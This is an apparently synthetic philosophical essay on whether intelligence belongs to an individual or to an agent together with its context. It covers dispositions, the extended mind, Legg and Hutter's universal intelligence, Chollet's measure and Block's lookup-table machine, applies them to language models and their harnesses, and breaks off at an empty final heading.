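# Is intelligence something that humans or machines possess? Individual, relational and distributed accounts, and what they imply for AI

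## What it means to say that a person or a machine has intelligence

In ordinary speech, intelligence is something a person has, like good eyesight or a long memory. Psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) research have mostly treated it the same way. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) says the standard analysis in both fields is that individual agents are intelligent, can perform many different tasks, and can all be measured on a single scale. The paper rejects that analysis and places intelligence in an agent together with its surroundings. Others place it in groups of people and their tools, in the judgement of observers, in the way a living being deals with its world, or in a field that no one owns. The disagreement matters for AI because people constantly talk about what a machine can do, and the accounts differ on whether the machine is the right thing to talk about.

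A student taking a maths exam with a calculator is asked what £2,000 grows to in seven years at 3.5 per cent compound interest. She sees that she has to multiply by 1.035 seven times, keys it in, copies down £2,544.56 and gets the marks. She might not have finished the multiplication by hand in the time allowed, and the calculator would have produced no answer without her. The exam rules give her the credit, but they don't settle whether the ability to answer the question belonged to her alone or to her and the calculator together.

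### Three questions inside the word "own"

One person may say that a student passed by her own intelligence, and another may object that it was not really her own. The word "own" conflates three questions here, and the example of a wine glass in a restaurant helps to distinguish them.

If a glass is fragile, the glass is the *bearer* of the fragility, meaning the thing we describe truly when we call it fragile. Whether it ever breaks also depends on other things, such as a stone floor and a careless elbow. The glass may belong to a restaurant, which can lock it in a cupboard or throw it out. We can therefore ask what bears a property, what its exercise depends on, and who has a claim to the bearer or control over it. Owning the glass does not make the restaurant fragile, and the elbow's part in breaking the glass does not make the fragility partly the elbow's.

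People often draw that kind of conclusion about intelligence. The argument "Nobody thinks alone, so nobody's intelligence is their own" infers who has intelligence from a fact about dependence. The student's answer did depend on the calculator, on the teacher who explained compound interest, and on whoever worked out the mathematics, but a person who believes that intelligence is wholly in the student's head can accept all of this. The argument "We built the program, so its intelligence is ours" makes the same kind of inference from a claim of ownership. A company can hold the rights to a program and be able to switch it off while it remains an open question whether the intelligent thing is the program, the company, or the program together with its users. Either conclusion could be right, but it would need a further premise, and most of the disagreement between the accounts is about what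 that premise could be.

Control is also ambiguous, since being in charge of a system can mean steering outcomes, having the authority to decide, being able to stop it, or being answerable for the result.

### Properties that stay put and properties that don't

Philosophers call a property *intrinsic* if a thing has it regardless of its surroundings. Mass is the usual example. Weight is not intrinsic. *Intrinsic and extrinsic properties* gives the example of a trip to the moon, which changes a person's weight but not their mass. Being an uncle is not intrinsic either, since a man becomes one when his sister has a child, whatever he is doing at the time.

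The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) describes a test from the philosopher David Lewis. If a property is intrinsic, a perfect duplicate of the thing has it too, wherever the duplicate is, whereas a duplicate in different surroundings may lack an extrinsic property. Many writers call extrinsic properties *relational*. That word fits weight and unclehood, but it is not strictly the opposite of "intrinsic", because a relation can hold entirely within one person, as when someone's legs are longer than their arms.

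Some claims about a person's intelligence can become false without any change in that person. The cleverest pupil in a school stops being the cleverest when a cleverer one enrols, just as Xanthippe became a widow when Socrates died, without anything having to change in her. It is harder to say whether abilities depend on a person's surroundings in the same way. Suppose a student can answer questions about compound interest with a calculator, and an atom-for-atom duplicate of her sits in a hall where calculators are banned. People who disagree about whether the duplicate has the same ability often agree about what will happen in the hall.

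They disagree about a *disposition*, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass in a cupboard is fragile even though nothing is breaking it. Barack and Jaegle argue that intelligence is a property of this type, because calling a student good at maths means not just that she has solved some problems, but that she could solve others she has never seen. They set a low threshold. Someone who makes bad pancakes still has some disposition to make pancakes, whereas a rock has no disposition to play tennis, even badly. They also note that two people can be equally intelligent with quite different brains, which counts against identifying intelligence with any particular mechanism.

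The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gathers the standard counterexamples to the view that a thing is fragile if it would break when struck, and two of them carry over to exams. A carefully packed glass will survive a knock, yet most people would say that it is still fragile and that the packing *masks* its fragility. Similarly, a student who fails an exam with a high fever may still have the ability it tests. In the opposite case, a man who hates styrofoam tears up a styrofoam dish whenever he hears someone strike it. The dish only *mimics* fragility, because the man causes it to break. A student with an accomplice whispering through an earpiece will also give right answers whenever anyone asks. So neither a failure nor a run of successes proves where an ability lies, and it is fair to ask whether a calculator is more like the accomplice or a pair of spectacles.

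For a long time most philosophers held that dispositions are intrinsic to their bearers. Lewis, for example, held that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Sydney Shoemaker's door key is an apparent counterexample. The key is disposed to open his front door, but it loses that disposition if the lock is changed, even though the metal stays the same. One can reply that the key only had a disposition to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps. Jennifer McKitrick answered that this reply does not cover every case, and listed weight, vulnerability, visibility and recognisability as dispositions that depend on surroundings. For example, building walls around a vulnerable town ends its vulnerability without changing any of the houses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry supports her view. Park (2017) rejects it in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*,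 partly by appealing to the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions even if it were the only thing in the world.

The dispute matters less directly here than it might seem, because even if every disposition is intrinsic to its bearer, the bearer may be bigger than one supposed. Barack and Jaegle give the example of a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket. Wired together, the three will light any working bulb, but no one or two of them will do so alone. The disposition to light bulbs therefore belongs to the whole, although each part contributes to it. There are thus two ways to deny that the student's ability is simply hers. The first is to say that she has it only thanks to her surroundings, as the key has its power to open the door. The second is to say that the ability belongs to the student-with-calculator and not to the student herself. Barack and Jaegle make this second,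 more surprising claim.

### Causing a process and being part of it

Anyone who expands the bearer of intelligence in this way needs a criterion for what to include. Flour is part of a loaf of bread, while the oven only causes the loaf to bake. Philosophers call the flour's relation to the loaf *constitution*. The distinction is important here because something can help cause intelligent behaviour without being part of whatever has the intelligence.

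Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that Andy Clark and David Chalmers make that mistake in their extended mind hypothesis. On this hypothesis, things outside the body, such as a notebook, can realise some of a person's mental states. Clark's conditions are roughly that the person reliably has the notebook to hand and habitually uses it, trusts its contents more or less automatically, and can easily get at the information when it is needed. Adams and Aizawa reply that these conditions describe how tightly the notebook is connected, or *coupled*, to the person, and that no amount of coupling makes one thing part of another. They illustrate this with an opening joke about a pencil that thinks two and two make four because a mathematician is holding it. Another example is the nerve cells that drive a muscle, which are coupled to it but are not part of it.

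This seems right as an objection to an inference. It does not show that tools are never parts of thinking, and Adams and Aizawa don't claim that it does. Showing that would require an account of what makes a process cognitive. They concede that psychology has no well-established account, and they offer their own. On their account, cognitive processes involve states that carry meaning without any social convention, unlike stop signs and written words, and as far as the evidence goes, such processes happen in brains and do not extend into the outside world. They regard this as an empirical fact that could have been otherwise. Piredda (2017) also notes this in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* before defending the extended mind against them. Clark also replied to them in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*.

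In the exam hall example, whether the calculator is part of the process or only background support depends on which process we mean. If we mean getting from the question to £2,544.56, the calculator did the multiplication, which is a stage of that process, so it would be odd to call the calculator mere background support. If we mean the student's thinking, the case is far less clear. Someone can consistently hold that the calculator is part of the calculation but not part of her mind.

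### Performance, ability, understanding

"Intelligence" is no easier to define than "own". In March 2021 the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, held a workshop for people from several disciplines who study intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) reports broad agreement that intelligence takes multiple forms and that different definitions suit different inquiries. The computer scientist Stephanie Forrest doubted that anyone could ever define it properly.

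Three senses of "intelligence" matter most for what follows. It can mean *successful performance*, such as giving the right answer. It can mean the *ability behind the performance*, the disposition that would also have produced right answers to other questions. Or it can mean *understanding*, a grasp of what one is doing and why it works. A student who has learnt the compound interest formula by rote may have the ability with very little understanding. Another student who understands compound interest may still get the wrong answer by hitting the wrong key on a calculator.

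If intelligence in the ability sense is just the disposition to succeed at tasks, then "she passed because she is intelligent" may explain little. A doctor in a play by Molière gives the same sort of explanation when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep. We learn that she didn't pass by luck, but not what the disposition rests on, and the rival accounts look for that in different places.

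Some early experiments that the neurologist John Krakauer described at the workshop show how far ability can go without understanding. A decapitated frog will still use its leg to wipe an irritant off its skin, and if that leg is amputated, it will switch to the other one. The frog succeeds and even adapts somewhat, but few people would say it knows what it is doing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this competence without comprehension. He reserved "intelligence" for something more demanding, the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do", by which he meant choosing well among many rules of thumb when no single one is enough. David Krakauer, the institute's president, was more willing to call a system intelligent for being good at one narrow thing. He pointed out that expertise often involves losing comprehension on purpose. Champion tennis players, for example, can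 think about strategy because they no longer think about their strokes.

*Consciousness* means having experiences, and it is separate from all three senses of intelligence. A person can feel a toothache without any performance, ability or understanding that an examiner would test for. Whether real understanding requires consciousness is contested, and Millhouse and colleagues found no consensus on how far a process must involve conscious comprehension to count as intelligent. Calling a machine intelligent in the sense of performance or ability therefore leaves open whether it experiences anything. Everyday verbs make this easy to forget. At the same workshop, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned that once people say a program is "reading" a text, they easily come to believe that it does something close to what human readers do.

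### Models, agents and harnesses

The machines discussed here are mostly built around *language models*, which are programs that continue text. Developers train a language model on large amounts of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next, and usually train it further to give useful answers. The model only receives and produces text, so it cannot look anything up, send a message or run a calculation on another machine unless other software carries out what it has written.

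That other software is the *harness*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent harness as the system that enables a model to act as an agent by processing inputs, managing tool calls and returning results. An *AI agent*, in this usage, is the model and the harness running together. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Lisbon. The model writes a search request, and the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then picks a flight and writes a booking request, which the harness sends. The model may well write that it has booked the flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, so it measures performance.

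Anthropic also notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model working together. Engineers therefore deal daily with the same problem as in the example of the student and her calculator. A score on a test of agents describes the model and harness together, and it takes further work to establish how much of that score the model would keep with a different harness or with none. The word "agent" can also mislead, because philosophers use it for any person, animal or machine that acts, and distinguish the agent from its context. That usage doesn't settle whether a harness is part of the agent or part of its context.

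### Six answers

On the individual view, intelligence is an ability that a single person, animal or machine has in itself and carries between settings. Barack and Jaegle's thesis of *extended intelligence* is that intelligence always belongs to an agent together with its context. Supporters of *distributed cognition* maintain that the thinking unit can be a group of people together with their instruments and inherited practices. On a *response-dependent* account, being intelligent consists partly in how suitable observers respond, as some philosophers say of being red. Enactivists identify cognition with the activity by which a living being maintains itself and makes sense of its world, and on stricter versions of *enactivism* only living beings can be intelligent. On the last view, intelligence is a field that people and machines take part in but none of them owns.

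## The view that intelligence belongs to the individual

People take their abilities with them when they move. The student who worked out the compound interest in the exam hall can do it again a year later in a bank, with a different calculator and a different person checking her figures. If she also learns the bank's software faster than the other trainees, her manager will expect her to cope with whatever replaces it. She is the common factor in these successes, so on the individual view the ability is hers. Her ability explains why she did well in both places and is a reason to expect that she will do well in a third.

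The argument has a gap, because the hall and the bank had other things in common. She had a calculator in both places, and the problems used a language and a number system that she had learnt from other people. But the other candidates had all of that too, and some of them failed. The individual view is strongest when explaining such differences between people, and psychologists based the first measurements of intelligence on those differences.

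### The general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even seemingly unrelated ones. He proposed that every test draws partly on a single general ability, *g*, and partly on an ability specific to that test. The statistical method that grew out of his work, *factor analysis*, starts from the correlations between test scores and looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, or factors, that would produce them.

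Suppose a vocabulary test has a correlation of 0.8 with g, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a shape puzzle 0.6. If g is the only thing the tests share, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with g. That gives 0.56 for vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.48 for vocabulary and puzzles, and 0.42 for arithmetic and puzzles. Researchers do the reverse, using the observed correlations between tests to estimate each test's correlation with g. In practice, a single factor doesn't fully explain the observed correlations, but it usually accounts for a large part of them.

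Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, report that standard intelligence tests are among the most stable in psychology, that they all measure roughly the same thing, and that they predict academic performance well. This is good evidence that people carry something from one test to the next.

It is weaker evidence that they carry one thing. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can arise without a general ability. A mind might have 100 tiny, independent abilities, with each test drawing on a random selection of them: 64 for vocabulary, 49 for arithmetic and 36 for puzzles. Vocabulary and arithmetic would share about 31 abilities because both use so many, which would produce a correlation of about 0.56. The other two pairs would have correlations of about 0.48 and 0.42. These are exactly the figures that g produced, so we cannot tell from the correlations which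 account is true.

Factor analysis also deals only with differences between people. If everyone in a group could read equally well, reading would contribute nothing to the correlations, although nobody could pass a written test without it. A calculator that every candidate has would also contribute nothing. A strong g therefore doesn't show how much of a performance comes from the person and how much from things that everyone tested shares. A general factor in the benchmark scores of AI systems has the same limitation.

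Finally, an IQ score ranks a person relative to a group. Modern tests fix the average at 100, so a person's score can fall when other people improve. Legg and Hutter thought a relative score would not work for machines, whose abilities vary enormously and change every year. They wanted a score that did not depend on what other agents could do.

### One score over all environments

For Legg and Hutter, an agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. The environment is whatever it interacts with. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, but an intelligent player will change the guess if the coins turn out to be biased. Their informal idea is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide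 range of environments, and the formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π (pi) is the agent, described by how likely it is to take each action given everything that has happened so far, and μ (mu) is an environment. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), so simpler environments count more. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

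The weights are meant to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong.

Since V is an expected reward, luck doesn't count. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and gives the player each note they say "yes" to. Any sensible player is saying "yes" every time by the thirteenth note, when the man shoots anyone who says it. A player who has missed the pattern may say "no" and survive, but the sensible player was still more intelligent. The score therefore measures an ability, in the sense of a disposition, and the ability is meant to be general. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, gets a very low score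 because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards would beat it. Legg and Hutter are not sure how well a human would do, since much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

An example with two environments, a maze and a card game, shows how much an agent's score depends on the weights. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and agent B's is 0.5 and 1.0. If K is 1 for the maze and 3 for the card game, their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. A then scores 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475, and B scores 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. Another reference machine might have a shorter description for the card game than for the maze, which would swap the two values of K. A would then score 0.2125 and B 0.5625.

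| Agent | Reward in maze | Reward at cards | Score with maze simpler | Score with cards simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.5625 |

B now leads, although neither agent has changed. This is more than a change of units, since switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never alters which of two days was hotter. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to K. But the swap in the table moves each K by only two bits, and that still multiplies or divides a weight by four.

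Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the effect can be extreme without that restriction. Its example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. One can construct an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first move and the maximum reward forever after any other first move. On a different reference machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.99. With a similar construction, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is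 "entirely subjective".

Counting all environments equally would avoid the choice of weights, but it would also make the measure useless. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show roughly that no method beats any other when we average over all possible problems with equal weight. For example, a program that has to predict three binary digits, one at a time, could face eight possible sequences. Among the sequences that begin the same way, half continue with 0 and half with 1. Whatever rule the program follows, it will average one and a half correct digits over the eight sequences, the same as if it guessed by tossing a coin. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems don't apply to their measure because it doesn't weight environments equally. That is correct, but it means that the weights have to be justified, and *A Decision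 Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the justification from Occam's razor.

A defender can say that nobody would seriously choose a reference machine that favours doing nothing, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. But no one has found a satisfactory account of what a natural machine would be. Markus Müller tried to derive one in 2010 from how easily machines can simulate each other, but the stable set of probabilities he was looking for does not exist. One could also require a machine with a short translator to some standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose the standard.

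A better defence of the individual view replaces the single scale that Barack and Jaegle reject with a profile of each individual's abilities. Anyone who wants a ranking then has to say which tasks matter. In a decathlon, whether the best sprinter or the best thrower wins depends on how many points the rules award for each event, but changing the rules doesn't alter how far anyone can throw. Likewise, A's rewards of 0.9 and 0.2 are the same in both versions of the toy case. The ranking is arbitrary, but that gives no reason to think the abilities are anywhere but in the agents.

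### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

High scores can also come from long practice. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is a poor guide to intelligence, because a system with enough built-in knowledge or training can be highly skilled at many tasks and still be unable to cope with anything new. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Measuring it means allowing for *priors* (what the system knows, or is built to do, before it starts), *experience* (the practice it gets) and *generalisation difficulty* (roughly, how far the tasks differ from what it has practised). *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as a fraction, with the speed at which a system acquires skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to acquire them.

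Suppose two people who start with the same knowledge reach the same standard at chess, one after 200 games and the other after 20,000. They are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. This definition fits the individual view, because the bank manager was relying on the trainee's ability to learn quickly when she expected the trainee to cope with new software.

Legg and Hutter would accept only part of this. Their measure already favours agents that learn quickly from little data, but they refuse to make efficient use of computing resources part of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent. Chollet does not try to cover all environments. He holds that a measure of intelligence always applies to some scope of tasks, and that we should compare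 general AI with human beings, with both starting from similar knowledge. This also gives some tasks more weight than others, but Chollet makes that choice openly.

Learning speed is probably not all we mean by intelligence. A judge of seventy may be slow to learn a new filing system and still decide hard cases better than any of her colleagues. The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished *fluid* from *crystallised* intelligence. *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) describes fluid intelligence as the ability to learn new skills and apply knowledge to new situations, and crystallised intelligence as the ability to build up knowledge and recall it. On Chollet's definition, the judge's accumulated skill is a product of her intelligence and not part of it. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) includes the sensible view that efficient learning is one manifestation of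 intelligence but probably not all of it.

### The machine with the stored answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine to argue that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Its builders work out and store every possible conversation of a set length, such as an hour, in which one side's replies are all sensible. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line. It could discuss any subject as well as its builders could, but only by looking up replies. Block concluded that the machine had no intelligence of its own and that the intelligence in its replies was its builders'.

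Nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine. An alphabet of 30 characters allows about 5 × 10^147 messages of just 100 characters, and the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is around 10^80. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If the machine is conceivable, two systems can behave in exactly the same way when one is intelligent and the other isn't, so the difference must lie in how they produce their behaviour. Defining intelligence as a disposition rather than a run of successes doesn't avoid this conclusion, because the table also contains replies to questions that nobody has asked yet.

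The same objection applies to the measures in the previous sections. Leike and Hutter proved that a stored table of any agent's early moves can get arbitrarily close to that agent's universal intelligence, because rewards in the distant future count for very little in their version of the measure. Legg and Hutter had already accepted this consequence, saying they don't care whether a machine uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, so long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

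That answer is reasonable for someone who wants to build capable machines, but it is less satisfactory on the question of who has the intelligence. The student with an accomplice whispering through an earpiece also gives right answers, and the table is like an accomplice who supplied all the answers in advance.

In *Intelligent Behaviour*, Coelho Mollo defends a more modest behavioural account, built from features that recur in the definitions scientists already use. He counts a system as intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, *general* (appropriate in a variety of circumstances), *flexible* (changing suitably when circumstances are new or uncertain), *goal-directed* (appropriate to goals the system plausibly has) and *adaptive* (changing suitably in the light of past dealings with the world). The account is neutral between species and between types of mechanism, but it excludes systems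 that are good at only one kind of task. A chess program can therefore choose its moves rationally without being intelligent.

Block's machine might well pass this test. Coelho Mollo replies that his account is a working tool for research, not a definition, so it may fail in contrived cases that the laws of nature rule out. He makes a similar allowance for people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. For them, he says, we have to rely on other considerations, such as whether they still have the dispositions to behave intelligently. This seems right, but it concedes something to Block. If a person can be intelligent without being able to show it, behaviour is evidence of intelligence and not what intelligence consists in, which fits Coelho Mollo's own description of his four features as symptoms.

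On the representational view, which draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske, an intelligent system must have internal states that stand for things in the world, and the meaning of those states must help cause its behavior. Dretske illustrated the second condition with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. A critic of AI can therefore argue that a language model's good answers give us no reason to call it intelligent, because they don't show that either condition holds.

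*Rethinking intelligence*, a conference paper from the University of Luxembourg, argues against both conditions. Scientists disagree about what a mental representation is, and definitions of intelligence in psychology, neuroscience and AI often don't require representations. It is also doubtful whether meanings cause behaviour even in people, and if they don't, the second condition implies that people aren't intelligent either. The paper recommends judging systems by their behavioural success, the complexity of their mechanism and the conditions under which they learn. By those criteria, it takes the intelligence of language models seriously but rates it below ours in important respects, since they need vastly more examples than a child and learn less flexibly. Unlike Coelho Mollo's account, this one considers more than behaviour. Block's machine would meet the first criterion, but it works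 by simple look-up and has learnt nothing, so a person can reject the representational view and still agree with Block that the machine isn't intelligent.

The question has become practical. Millière (2026) describes a debate in which some researchers credit language models with human-like capacities and others put their performance down to shallow pattern matching. No model can contain Block's complete table, but a model can have memorised the answers to a particular test. A student who had seen the exam paper in advance could write down £2,544.56 without knowing any mathematics, and an examiner could expose her by changing the interest rate. New questions will expose any system that relies only on memorised answers, because no real table is complete, but correct answers to them don't show how a system produced them.

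### Where the individual stops

All these measures require someone to specify the agent in advance. Legg and Hutter allow π to be an algorithm or a human being pushing buttons on a keyboard. It could also be the student together with her calculator, and the pair would get its own score, probably higher than hers. The same applies to a language model with its harness. A high score therefore can't show that it was right to define the agent as the person alone or the model's weights alone.

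Even reward is hard to assign to either the agent or its environment. Legg and Hutter put it in the environment, but they admit that human rewards and punishments, such as the pain of touching something hot, arise inside us and perhaps belong to the agent. They kept reward in the environment because an agent with full control of its reward could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

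Coelho Mollo allows for collective mechanisms as well as individual ones. He adds that explanations based on inner representations tend to leave out the contribution of maps, language, social conventions and other people, and that what counts as flexible behaviour depends partly on a system's body and surroundings. Hochberg set out to describe the abilities of any system, from physical systems to AI, and found that he had to include *proxies*, his word for support that was not part of the system at its inception, such as a calculator. A defender of the individual view can reply that calculators, maps and colleagues only help to cause intelligent behaviour, but that reply depends on the unsettled question of what makes a process cognitive.

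## The view that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context

Barack and Jaegle try to work out who has an ability without first deciding what makes a process cognitive. They begin by asking which collection of parts has a given disposition, a question that applies to batteries as well as people. Their argument has four steps.

1. Intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks successfully.
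2. A disposition belongs to the smallest system that can show it, as the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the battery, wire and socket together.
3. An agent without a suitable context generally cannot perform its tasks.
4. Intelligence therefore belongs to the agent in its context.

On this view, "context" means physical surroundings, other agents, and cultural products such as language and technology. The view is about what has intelligence, not about how people use the word "intelligent" or how examiners should test for it. Intelligence could belong to the student together with her calculator even if everyone went on saying that she is good at maths.

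Few people would deny the third step. The second does most of the work, and Barack and Jaegle defend it with a test.

### The autofink test

They hold that whenever something has a disposition, some "if" sentence is true of it, such as "if someone struck this glass, it would break". The philosopher C. B. Martin described an apparent counterexample. A wire can conduct electricity, but a device makes it go dead the moment anyone connects it to a charged battery. The wire seems to have the disposition to conduct, yet the sentence "if someone connected this wire to a charged battery, it would conduct" is false. Martin called the device an electro-fink, and Barack and Jaegle use *fink* for anything that stops a disposition from showing.

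Barack and Jaegle reply that ordinary wires don't behave like this. Somebody has to add something, such as a second wire that short-circuits the first, and the wire with the addition is a different system from the wire alone. An *autofink* would be a system that had a disposition but whose own make-up prevented it from showing that disposition. They argue that autofinks can't exist, because if part of a system ensures that the system won't respond, it was never disposed to respond.

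This gives them a way to check a candidate. We assume that it has the disposition, supply the stimulus and see whether it responds. If it doesn't, either it lacks the disposition or we have picked out the wrong system. Each part of the bulb circuit fails this check, and so does each pair of parts. The parts do have other dispositions. The battery, for instance, will drive a current through any wire attached to it, which differs from a disposition to light bulbs.

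The claim that nothing can be its own fink is open to doubt. A pianist may be able to play a sonata but freeze whenever someone asks her to, because of nerves that are as much a part of her as her skill. Most people would say she has the ability but something in her blocks it. Barack and Jaegle would have to say that she isn't disposed to play on request, or else find some other system that is. They also leave aside masked dispositions, such as the fragility of a carefully packed glass, and admit that these may be a problem. This gap is serious because an agent without its usual tools may be more like the packed glass than like a battery without a wire.

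### Otto's notebook

Barack and Jaegle take their main example from the extended mind hypothesis. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

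Clark and Chalmers add a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but has written "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and they say he has a different belief from Otto's. If they are right, Otto's belief fails Lewis's duplicate test and is not an intrinsic property of his body.

This view rests on what philosophers call the *parity principle*. If a part of the world does something that we would readily count as thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. Clark and Chalmers illustrate this with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds on the screen, including about 200 to choose the button, and about 1,000 in the imagination. They also found that players often press the button to find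 out whether a shape will fit, not just to put it in place. If a player had a brain implant that turned shapes as fast as the computer does, we would probably count its operations as part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers ask what justifies treating the button differently.

One answer is that real mental abilities are portable, and that this is why we credit the student rather than her calculator when she succeeds both in the exam hall and at the bank. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with this answer, but they point out that people could carry calculators everywhere, and that brains also lose abilities temporarily, through sleep or drink. In their view, a resource must generally be there when the person needs it. They add a fourth condition to those of availability, easy access and automatic trust, which is that Otto consciously accepted the information in the past. They are less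 sure that belief requires this fourth condition.

In Clark and Chalmers's hypothesis, Otto still has the belief, but he consists of a body and a notebook. Barack and Jaegle go further, because they also include surroundings that nobody would call part of Otto.

### Three forgetful walkers

In their version, all three walkers have Alzheimer's disease, and Otto has no notebook. He sets out from his hotel for the Metropolitan Museum, turning at random but avoiding traffic and the East River. He eventually gets there because Manhattan's streets form a regular grid. Notto has a notebook and arrives sooner and more reliably. Wotto has gone hiking, lost his phone, and can't find his way back to his car.

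Neither Otto nor Wotto has any aid to memory, but streets limit where Otto can go, and the woods don't limit Wotto in the same way. Barack and Jaegle conclude that even Otto's modest ability to navigate belongs to Otto-in-Manhattan. They infer that every agent considered alone would be an autofink, because no agent can perform a task without the things it needs.

Barack and Jaegle apply the test to Otto twice and get different results. At first they say that he passes, because he would find his way if someone placed him in Manhattan. Later they say that Otto without Manhattan fails. Manhattan is part of the stimulus the first time and part of the system the second time. The same choice arises with the bulb, which they treat as the stimulus and leave out of the system, even though no light appears without it. Someone could equally treat the wire and socket as part of the stimulus. The battery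 alone would then pass, because it would light a bulb if someone connected the two through a wire and a socket.

A fragile glass raises the same question, since it breaks only if something strikes it. Barack and Jaegle can leave the stone floor out of what is fragile, because hitting the floor is the stimulus. But a defender of the individual view can say that being handed a calculator is part of the stimulus for the student. The test identifies a bearer only after someone has decided what belongs to the stimulus, and the two sides disagree mostly about that decision in the case of the student and her calculator.

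### Oxygen, carbon dioxide and the notebook

Barack and Jaegle themselves raise a related problem, which they call profound. A plant is disposed to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do it, but carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant. Their test doesn't distinguish the parts of a system from things that merely support it, because if we keep adding things until the system succeeds, we include everything it needs.

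They therefore add a *specificity condition*. Something counts as part of the intelligent system only if it belongs to the smallest system that passes the autofink test and is not also present across other types of task. Otto can't navigate without oxygen, but he can't play tennis or solve equations without it either, so oxygen is only a support. His notebook of street directions counts as part of the system because he needs it to navigate but not to play tennis.

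One objection is that Otto is present in all his tasks, so the condition should exclude him too. Barack and Jaegle answer that they are asking which parts of the context to add to a given agent: "For better or worse, we presuppose the agent." Their answer is consistent, but it means their method can't show that the agent is the right place to start.

Barack and Jaegle claim only that the two conditions capture a range of central cases, not that together they are necessary or sufficient for finding the intelligent system. They expect some troublesome cases, and carbon dioxide seems to be one. A plant needs it to produce oxygen but not to draw up water, so it is specific to one type of activity and the condition would include it. Barack and Jaegle wrote the condition for agents and tasks, and could say that it doesn't apply to plants, but then the original problem has no solution.

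The condition also works against Clark and Chalmers's example of Otto's notebook, which they consider part of his mind partly because he uses it for everything. For Barack and Jaegle, the more types of task he uses it for, the more it resembles oxygen. They could reply that the page with the museum's address helps only with finding the museum, even if the notebook as a whole helps with everything. That reply is harder to make about language, which they list as a part of human contexts and which people use in almost everything they do.

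### No single scale

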